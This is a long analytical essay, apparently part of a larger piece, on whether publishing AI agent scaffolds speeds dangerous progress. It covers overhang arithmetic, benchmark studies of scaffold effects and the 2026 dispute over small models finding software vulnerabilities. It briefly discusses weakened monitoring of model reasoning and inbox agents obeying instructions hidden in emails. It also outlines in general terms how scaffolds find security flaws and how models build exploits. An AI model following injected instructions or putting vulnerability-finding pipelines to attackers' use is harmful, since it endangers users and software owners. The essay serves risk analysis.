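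A later contributor to the thread cited research in which models did badly at chaining several facts together unless they wrote out the intermediate ones. The critic replied that models already answer difficult questions immediately, with no visible reasoning. OpenAI's statement fits the critic's forecast better, although reduced monitorability still allows some monitoring.

If an inbox agent forwards ten messages to a stranger, the scaffold's log will record that it did. But if the model's written reasoning is unreliable, the owner may not be able to tell, even from an excellent log, whether the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email or misunderstood a request. Those two faults need different repairs. Readable steps are therefore a weaker reason for publishing scaffolds than they were in 2023.

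### The overhang and its arithmetic

Christiano also made an argument about the timing of progress in agent design. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a great deal, cheap improvements would accumulate unused. Eventually someone would notice, investment would increase sharply, and agents would improve very quickly when the models inside them were already powerful. He called the unused improvements "dry tinder", and others call this an overhang. Sharing designs early would use up some of these improvements while models were still weak.

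Mowshowitz had made a similar argument that spring, which he called "agent overhang". He thought people were certain to turn models into agents whatever anyone said, so it was better for them to start with models too weak to do much harm. Mistakes would then serve as warnings. A commenter called this really bad reasoning. The commenter said that the main evidence that people would not hold back from building agents was Auto-GPT itself, and that the AI safety community had hardly tried asking them to.

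Christiano considered a case where publishing a design brings progress forward by one day. People preparing for powerful AI lose a day of preparation now, but they get part of it back because the design has used up an easy improvement, which slows later progress. He guessed that they would regain half a day and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day.

He also thought a later day would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because more researchers would by then be working on the problem and they would be studying systems much more like the dangerous ones. He expected the value of a day to double several more times for governments, which respond mainly to what AI can already do.

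If *r* is the part of a day that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net gain, measured in present days, is

*r* × *v* − 1.

With Christiano's central guesses this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Part of the day that comes back | A later day is worth the same as a day now | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
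|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Across the range Christiano considered reasonable, and using his figure of two for the value of a later day, publishing a design could lose a full day or gain most of one. For this reason he called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents, though he tentatively guessed that the effect was good once he counted the benefit of readable steps. The arithmetic suggests that acceleration may do less harm than people fear, but it doesn't establish that acceleration is good.

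A return of half a day is high, because the average return across all kinds of AI progress has to be zero, as Christiano himself noted. If every kind moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner and none of that day would be recovered. Agent design could return more than the average only because it was neglected. Christiano expected heavily funded areas to return less, and some to have negative returns.

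Some readers thought he had overestimated how much time would be regained later. One wrote that builders who practise on weak models learn how to get more out of strong ones, so work on agents now could speed up later progress as well as use up easy improvements. Another pointed out that the calculation assumes no catastrophe happens first. If there were a 10% chance that the next big jump in ability was the catastrophe, the expected value of that half-day would drop from 1 to 0.9, and a trade that broke even would lose a tenth of a day.

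The case for publishing has probably weakened since 2023. Agent design is no longer neglected, as Codex, Symphony and the wide use of the Model Context Protocol show. If the share of lost time that is regained later has fallen to 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five present days to make up for the loss. Some of the valuable later days that Christiano had in mind have also arrived, so losing a day now matters more than it did then. A publisher who relies on the overhang argument today would need to show that a particular design contains improvements the large companies have overlooked, but such a design is also the kind most likely to speed those companies up.

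Nobody can check whether past sharing gained any time. The argument also depends on scaffolds adding substantially to what a model can do, because otherwise there was never much unused capability for them to release.

### Knowing what agents can do

Christiano put more weight on a separate claim, that people handle AI better when they know what it can do. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Governments act when they see dangerous abilities, and better information makes reckless policies harder to defend. Even a careful developer can make mistakes, for instance by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

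He accepted that the same information would speed up progress somewhat, by attracting investment and showing researchers what to fix, but he considered this the smaller effect. People who work with models every day already know roughly what their strengths and weaknesses are, so published results mostly inform outsiders such as officials. The companies trying hardest to go faster were also running short of chips and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would not relieve those shortages. He also doubted that single ideas mattered much. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently thought of having a model write out its reasoning.

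He guessed that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. He called this a wild guess, and nobody has measured the benefits or the harms. The answer would change only if he were wrong by a factor of at least five, but an error that large is quite possible when both quantities are guesses. He might also have counted the harm that secrecy can do. One reader observed that some people had expected agents like Auto-GPT while many who worried about AI safety were surprised, and suggested that a habit of withholding risky ideas could leave safety researchers behind the people they were trying to keep up with.

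The claim about sharing test results doesn't depend on the ones about agent design. A commenter who was much less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents was harmless still agreed with him about sharing results, and Christiano replied that either reason was enough by itself. He was most confident about the claim on test results, but it may not justify publishing a recipe, because a tester can often report what agents can do without explaining how to build the best one.

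### Publishing the test without the agent

In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, the programmer Thomas Broadley (2023) describes building an agent from GPT-4, a command line and a web browser, and giving it most of the tasks ARC Evals had given its own agents. It completed everything that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which none of theirs had managed. On one harder task, installing a language model on a rented server, it did slightly worse than the best of ARC Evals' agents. Broadley estimated that he had spent two or three hours improving the prompt.

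The redactions had evidently not stopped a capable outsider from building an equivalent agent. This is weak evidence about whether redaction would protect more valuable secrets, because ARC Evals had intended its agents to perform about as well as those already in public use. Broadley's set-up also differed from the original in that he ran the agent on his own laptop and gave it fewer accounts and passwords.

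Broadley hesitated to publish his code because he didn't want to accidentally advance the best agents. But he also thought any programmer could easily write the same thing, as could a non-programmer with help from ChatGPT. One commenter advised him to publish the test and keep any state-of-the-art agent private. Companies could then measure their models, and researchers could build agents that refuse dangerous actions, without the release giving anyone a better agent. Another commenter thought one more benchmark would attract little unwanted attention because so many start-ups were already promoting their own agents.

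In a further reply, the commenter wrote that if the code is easy to reproduce, that reduces the good that publication does as much as the harm, so it can't turn a bad decision into a good one. This is right if both effects shrink together, but they may not. In the invented example with ten thousand builders, the fixes that prevented accidents kept their value even when few people needed the recipe. Broadley's agent was unlikely to prevent many accidents, so the commenter may have been right about his case. Broadley eventually published the agent as part of METR's collection of materials for testing agents.

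The advice to publish tests but keep agents private assumes that publishing tests speeds up progress less than publishing agents, though some people believe the opposite. *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, January 2025) describes an experiment on whether models could do a minimal kind of science by discovering a hidden rule about lists of numbers. In the discussion, one of the researchers was reluctant to put much effort into improving the scaffold, and especially to publish the improvements, for fear of speeding up capabilities.

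A commenter answered that a good benchmark did far more in that direction than a simple scaffold. When the company Sakana AI published a system for automated research, the commenter argued, its exact scaffold mattered less than the news that language models could, in a limited way, do science from start to finish. The whole field had likewise learned from results on hard tests such as ARC-AGI and FrontierMath that OpenAI's approach was working. The researcher conceded that this might be true, but was sceptical of any argument general enough to rule out testing altogether, since nobody can choose safety measures for abilities they don't know about.

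If the commenter was right, ARC Evals had withheld the less potent half of its work. The history of Auto-GPT supports this, because an account of the tests inspired Richards. But the commenter was considering simple scaffolds, and allowed that an extraordinarily good one might be different. The argument therefore offers some reassurance to anyone publishing an ordinary design, but does little to settle whether a team should publish what it has spent months learning about how to make its agent reliable.

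METR has since moved a long way towards what Christiano wanted. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes tests in which AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning research problems. The experts narrowly beat the best agent when both had eight hours and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, although one agent wrote a piece of low-level code that ran faster than any expert's. METR released the test environments, the experts' data and the agents' trajectories (step-by-step records of what each agent did). ARC Evals had cut the equivalent transcripts from the first version of its report in 2023.

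## How much the scaffold adds to what the model can do

A common defence of publishing agent recipes is that a better recipe gives a criminal little, because anyone with a good model can get most of what it has to offer from an ordinary scaffold. Christiano's argument about the overhang depends on a better scaffold adding a lot.

The claim is that, with the model and the tasks held fixed, replacing a competent scaffold with a better one changes the success rate little. The comparison starts from a competent scaffold because someone without the new protocol would use the best scaffold they could already get. Agents behave partly at random, so the same agent may file a batch of messages correctly one day and misfile some of them the next. A change of scaffold therefore matters only if it makes more difference than running the old scaffold again. The size of that difference can usefully be compared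 with the effect of changing the model.

To confirm the claim, an experiment would need enough tasks and repeated runs to rule out a large gain across several models and kinds of work. A finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence, since a small experiment can miss a large effect. A gain would refute the claim only if it recurred in repeated runs, appeared on tasks the builder had not tuned the scaffold for, and was measured against a scaffold people already use.

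An agent needs a scaffold, but a small one is enough. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, includes a minimal scaffold of 90 lines.

### Studies that found little difference

In February 2026 METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones that companies had tuned for their own models. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals so that Triframe can carry out the top-rated one.

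METR then resampled its results many times to see how easily chance could change the winner. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so OpenAI's own scaffold looked slightly worse than Triframe for OpenAI's model, though the difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages show how often a scaffold came out ahead but not by how much, so they don't exclude a moderate gain. METR also gives reasons why the commercial scaffolds may have underperformed. Its software for connecting them to the tests was rough, and people mostly use both products interactively, checking the work as it goes. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report to a user who did not exist, sometimes offering to do more. A token shortage probably didn't hold Claude Code back, because raising its limit from 8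 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the model that may suit Codex better. It doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares three open-source scaffolds, each run with two models, on 50 command-line tasks.

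| Scaffold | Tasks solved with Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved with MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen / MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15 million / 1.55 million |

With the same model, success rates differ between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for that largest gap runs from 0 to 18. Token use differs by a factor of about 40. Some of that difference may come from how each program counts tokens, and providers charge less for text they have already processed, so costs would probably differ by less than token counts.

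Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds almost the same standing instructions and the same playbook of four skills, so their experiment mainly compared tools, loops and the handling of long conversations. Prompts are also an important part of a recipe, but the experiment could not show how much they add.

Vats and Golev also ran each combination only once, so luck may explain part of any gap. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by repeating many of their runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Most of the runs used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems in open-source software. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13%. Rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%.

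Liu and Han used a larger set of 445 easier tasks to put limits on the difference between scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and the 90% interval excludes a gap of more than 2 points. For individual models, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, which its own developer makes, than in the other two scaffolds. It solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

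Some combinations of model and scaffold did stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower on the easier tasks than the other two scaffolds, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks over two runs, but on the larger set the two were less than 2 points apart. A recipe that fixed the length-limit problem might help only people who run that Qwen model.

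Liu and Han provide the best support for the bottleneck claim, at least for ordinary coding work. But a small effect can still matter. In the invented example with ten thousand builders, making the criminals 4% more effective turned a reduction in harm into a slight increase. A limit of 5 points doesn't rule out a gain of that size, though success at repairing software is at best a rough stand-in for success at crime.

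### Studies that found large differences

Scaffolds used to matter more, even for coding. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest available model in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a good scaffold improved results more than one generation of progress in models did.

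The institute's latest tests showed signs that the two lines were converging. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or builders had not caught up with the newest models. Liu and Han's results fit the first two explanations equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 93% of their easier tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

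*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but this 28-point gap was the largest in the experiment, and Opus was the most capable of the three Anthropic models. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

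The 28-point gap probably overstates what a better scaffold would do in normal use. It leaves out many Opus runs that were spoiled by a fault in the provider's service, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Starace switched off the models' written reasoning, and a separate planning step may help a model more when it can't write out its reasoning first.

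His result does show that better models don't necessarily make scaffolds less important. But *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests combinations of models and scaffolds, found that weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). Nobody can yet predict from a model's general ability how much it will gain from a scaffold.

The largest gap on a current model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Using fewer actions earns a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model plays through a minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's service that preserve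 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but luck is very unlikely to explain a 37-point gap, and the adapter scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. Even with effort set to none, it beat the Standard harness at maximum. Its best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

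OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a scaffold can lower a model's score this much. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test for a poor score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

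An inbox agent in a similar harness might have a record that it left a message from the bank unfiled, but not the reason, so it would have to reassess the message at every step.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline scaffold. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness minimal so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. A large gain over such a harness shows how much the model was missing, but it is weaker evidence of how much someone who copied the better scaffold would gain over those already in public use. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which the same scaffold solved 19.1% of a coding benchmark with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. METR's ReAct loop is also simple, but it evidently gives the model everything it needs for METR's tasks.

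Claude Opus 5 seems to have been missing quite basic tools on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes giving it a command line, ordinary file tools and a log of past moves. The model wrote 734 small programs over 25 games and completed every level, while its score on the official harness was 30.16%. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure, and the two scores come from different sets of games, so the difference is only a rough guide to the scaffold's effect. Strands Agents published its code.

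*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested additions to Codex, which already had a command line and files that lasted through each game. The plainest version kept a written description of how the game worked. The others had to express that description as a running program, then simplify it, and finally check it against every recorded move. With two earlier models, using the stronger model or more reasoning often helped more than these additions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the plainest version completed every public level.

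Rodionov's most elaborate version ranked first in all four settings of the main study, though sometimes narrowly, and it used far more resources. Sol is also newer than the public games, so its results may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But even on the benchmark with the widest gaps between scaffolds, most of the gain appears to come from parts that any competent coding agent already has. If "competent" includes having a way to remember, the evidence here supports the bottleneck claim better than the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests.

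A scaffold that handles memory badly hurts an agent more on some tasks than on others. An agent repairing software can reopen the files to see what it has done, but an agent playing a game without file tools has only its reasoning and notes to preserve what it has learned about the rules. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, report both large and small effects from one open-source scaffold. The scaffold, also called Prime Agent, stores long documents in files that the model can search with code. In one test of gathering facts from a long text, this raised the model GLM-5.2's score to 0.70, from 0.42 with another scaffold. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the choice of scaffold had little effect on the final records.

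Training can make a scaffold either more or less important. Older models may have needed a scaffold to break a job into steps because they had little practice doing it themselves, and developers have since trained models to act as agents. That would help to explain the convergence on SWE-bench, although the UK AI Security Institute doesn't claim to know the cause. Training can also make a model dependent on one way of working. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, reports that open models fine-tuned on records from the OpenHands scaffold did well in that scaffold and substantially worse in others. The same models without that training showed no such difference. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for Sol's poor scores, saying that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in view.

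A scaffold that suits the model may therefore help more than one with a cleverer design, but evidence from companies' pairings of their own models and scaffolds is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. METR found no advantage for Codex with the same model. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, and mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten a conversation that has grown too long, so the roughly 16-point gap may be due more to mini-SWE-agent's limits than to any special fit between GPT-5 and Codex.

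Scaffolds with similar success rates can also differ in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found no reliable difference in success between Claude Code and OpenCode, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Money may not limit someone attacking a single company, but it does limit someone who wants an agent to read a hundred thousand stolen mailboxes. A cheaper scaffold removes that constraint, even if it can't solve any new tasks.

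### What publication adds in each case

If a new coding scaffold performs like those already in public use, publishing it adds little danger. Safety researchers also learn little from it about the model's abilities, since they would have measured much the same success rate with an ordinary agent loop. Its publisher therefore can't fairly claim both that it is harmless because scaffolds hardly matter and that researchers need it to find out what the model can do.

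When a scaffold adds a lot, publishing it does more to help both testers and attackers. A government that judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its score on the bare harness would have underestimated it. OpenAI's explanation corrects that mistake, but anyone who rents the model can also use the explanation to build a more capable agent. The added danger was probably small in this case because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out about the later Astra result. An undocumented method with an equally large effect would be far more useful to attackers and more important for testers to know about.

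Scaffolds that add similar capability can still differ in their risk of accidents. Vats and Golev's three scaffolds had similar success rates but failed in different ways, and each showed the same tendencies with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. For an inbox agent, stopping at a confusing message is much safer than forwarding it to the wrong person. A recipe that makes agents stop in such cases could prevent accidents without giving a criminal much extra ability, so publishing it may be useful even if it scores low for added capability.

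Any one published design may also give only a brief advantage. *Harness Engineering* compared eight coding agents with their versions from three months earlier and found that they had copied one another's plug-in formats and even the exact names of customisation functions. A good idea in one popular scaffold soon spreads to others, where people will use it without having read the original design.

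All these measurements come from tasks such as repairing software, answering questions and playing puzzle games. Only six of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks concerned computer security, and the agents solved between 8% and 17% of them, which is too few to compare scaffolds. It is still disputed whether a good method makes a larger difference to finding software vulnerabilities.

A publisher can at least measure a new scaffold's effect on the abilities it is meant to improve. By Liu and Han's figures, a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The publisher should compare the new scaffold with the best public one, run both repeatedly, and include some tasks long enough for memory lapses to affect the results.

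## The 2026 dispute over whether small models with a good method match a restricted one

People disagree most about the value of a good method when the task is finding security flaws in software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology companies and open-source developers. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before similar models became common. By 9 April Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security start-up AISLE, had replied that cheap models could do much of the same work inside a good system.

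Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to its models, and AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, which it advertises with Fort's results in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*.

### What Anthropic described and what it withheld

Anthropic's researchers described their method on the day of the announcement, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They ran the model in Claude Code, the company's ordinary coding agent, on a system isolated from the internet, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those it had ranked as most promising, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important.

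Fort recognised the method, which is described in four paragraphs, as very close to what AISLE and others had already built. Carlini and colleagues also reported that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and the details of nearly all the flaws it had found. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had them in April. It did not treat scaffolds as a secret, and Carlini and colleagues advised companies without access to Mythos Preview to start designing their own with models already on sale.

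Anthropic was also more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. An attacker who has found a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks concerned them most and was a primary reason for the restricted release.

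### Eight models and two famous flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight other models the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in FreeBSD and an older one in OpenBSD. Most of the models have open weights. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Some of the others are harder to call small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token.

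All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, a fairly simple mistake. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which takes some mathematical reasoning, and another worked out part of it.

A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran it on most of the other models, usually three times each.

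| Model | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Correctly cleared the repaired code | Worked out the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | Fully |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not reported | No |

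Three of the models gave the same answer every time, whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the original code is almost no evidence that they can find flaws. GPT-OSS-120b is the exception, and it is also the model that solved the OpenBSD problem.

Fort ran another false-positive test on more than 25 models, using a short exercise that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 passed, while many larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI failed, as did GPT-OSS-120b. Fort concludes that ability in computer security is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at everything and a larger one may do worse. However, he first ran this exercise in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer models pass it.

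### Why an isolated function is easier

Fort discloses that each model received the vulnerable function (a short, named block of code) directly. In the FreeBSD test, the prompt also explained what the function did and which value came from the network. The prompts often contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points towards the OpenBSD flaw. The models answered in a single call, without tools or the ability to run code. Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

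Someone searching a whole codebase doesn't know which function to look at, and nearly all of them are sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises all ten but also flags a fifth of the sound functions will report about 2,000 functions, and 99.5% of its reports will be wrong. The searcher also has to show that an attacker can reach the flaw, which may depend on code in several other files. Fort's prompt supplied some of that information.

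In evelinag's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), a discussion thread about Fort's article, one commenter agreed that nobody needs Mythos to find complex vulnerabilities but thought the hints made the results "somewhat misleading". Another pointed to Fort's answer that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search step by step until the model sees a small piece of code with the relevant context. Fort says both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do this.

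This is only partly true in Anthropic's case. The scaffold that Carlini and colleagues describe directs each copy of the model to a file, which may contain well over a thousand lines, without indicating what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had to narrow the search further itself. Fort's first tests did not settle whether a scaffold could do that further narrowing for a much weaker model.

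### Scanning the whole kernel

Fort tried to answer this later in April in *System Over Model*, which describes nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that passes every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model summarizes the file's security, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for a word or name, but it can't run anything or choose where to look next.

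On the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models each found the known flaw in at least one of three attempts. Five never reported it in the repaired version, and the sixth did so once. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function every time when it worked alone, but cleared it every time with the scaffold. This is good evidence that a scaffold can correct a weak model's mistakes, though three attempts per model is a very small sample.

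Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan took 10 hours and produced hundreds of findings. Fort's team sorted them by the program's confidence scores and examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort wrote. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on six models, cost under $100 in model fees.

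That price doesn't include the time of the people who reviewed the findings, and the coding assistants may have been much stronger than GPT-5.4-nano. The scan also might not have led anyone to Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. Fort argues that any scan that includes the flaw's file would find it, because the program treats each file separately. But a reviewer who reads only the top 40 of several hundred reports would miss the flaw if it ranked lower.

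AISLE released nano-analyzer publicly, so anyone could check the claim. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Anthropic had found, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. At first both appeared to fail. With Gemma 4 31B, the program approved 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, it approved 21 findings and classed the known flaw as uncertain.

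Repeating the runs changed the result. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. False alarms remained a problem, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate test on the known flaw, the new stage kept it all five times.

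clearbluejar sells courses on this kind of work and designed the extra stage knowing the right answer, so it may do less well on unfamiliar code. Even so, an outsider took a published recipe, ran it for about $12 and improved it without changing the model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Neither Fort nor clearbluejar ran Mythos Preview, so their tests can't show how much a better model would have added. In Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the severity of the worst crash in each run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the most severe level, complete control of the program, on ten targets, while the older models did not reach it on any.

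In a separate experiment on flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences absent, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Going by the developer's own figures, the better model seems to have roughly doubled the number of minor crashes and increased the number of working exploits far more.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar view from public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It found the advance in finding vulnerabilities much harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to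 $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to comparing models in the same harness. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other leading models in the same harness found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but stopped before connecting them into a working attack. Cloudflare gives no counts, and the other models were also frontier models, much stronger than the ones Fort used.

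Cloudflare also found that the method mattered a great deal. When asked to search a repository, an ordinary coding agent produced findings but covered very little of the code. Results improved when Cloudflare split the work into many narrow tasks and had a separate agent try to disprove each finding. Cloudflare published the stages of this harness, which Mythos Preview had helped improve. People can therefore use some of the restricted model's contribution with other models.

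Fort accepts the distinction between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he claims only that AISLE matches Mythos at discovery, based on public credits for confirmed vulnerabilities. He counts three credits each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD. In one OpenSSL release, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, for a flaw that AISLE had also reported. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* credits AISLE with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the file-transfer software curl, and Mythos Preview with finding one.

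Those credits show that AISLE is good at finding flaws, but not how hard each company searched. AISLE had also been reporting flaws in curl for months before Mythos Preview arrived. According to Axios, AISLE's system combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained on its own security expertise. Its record therefore doesn't show what someone could do with an unmodified small model and a published scaffold.

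### Which part is sensitive

If Anthropic is right, the model is what attackers lack. Restricting it then protects people, and the method can be public because it adds little for someone with a weaker model. If Fort is right, attackers can already get an adequate model, so the method is the sensitive part. Anthropic would then have restricted the wrong thing, and AISLE would have made public a working example of the dangerous method.

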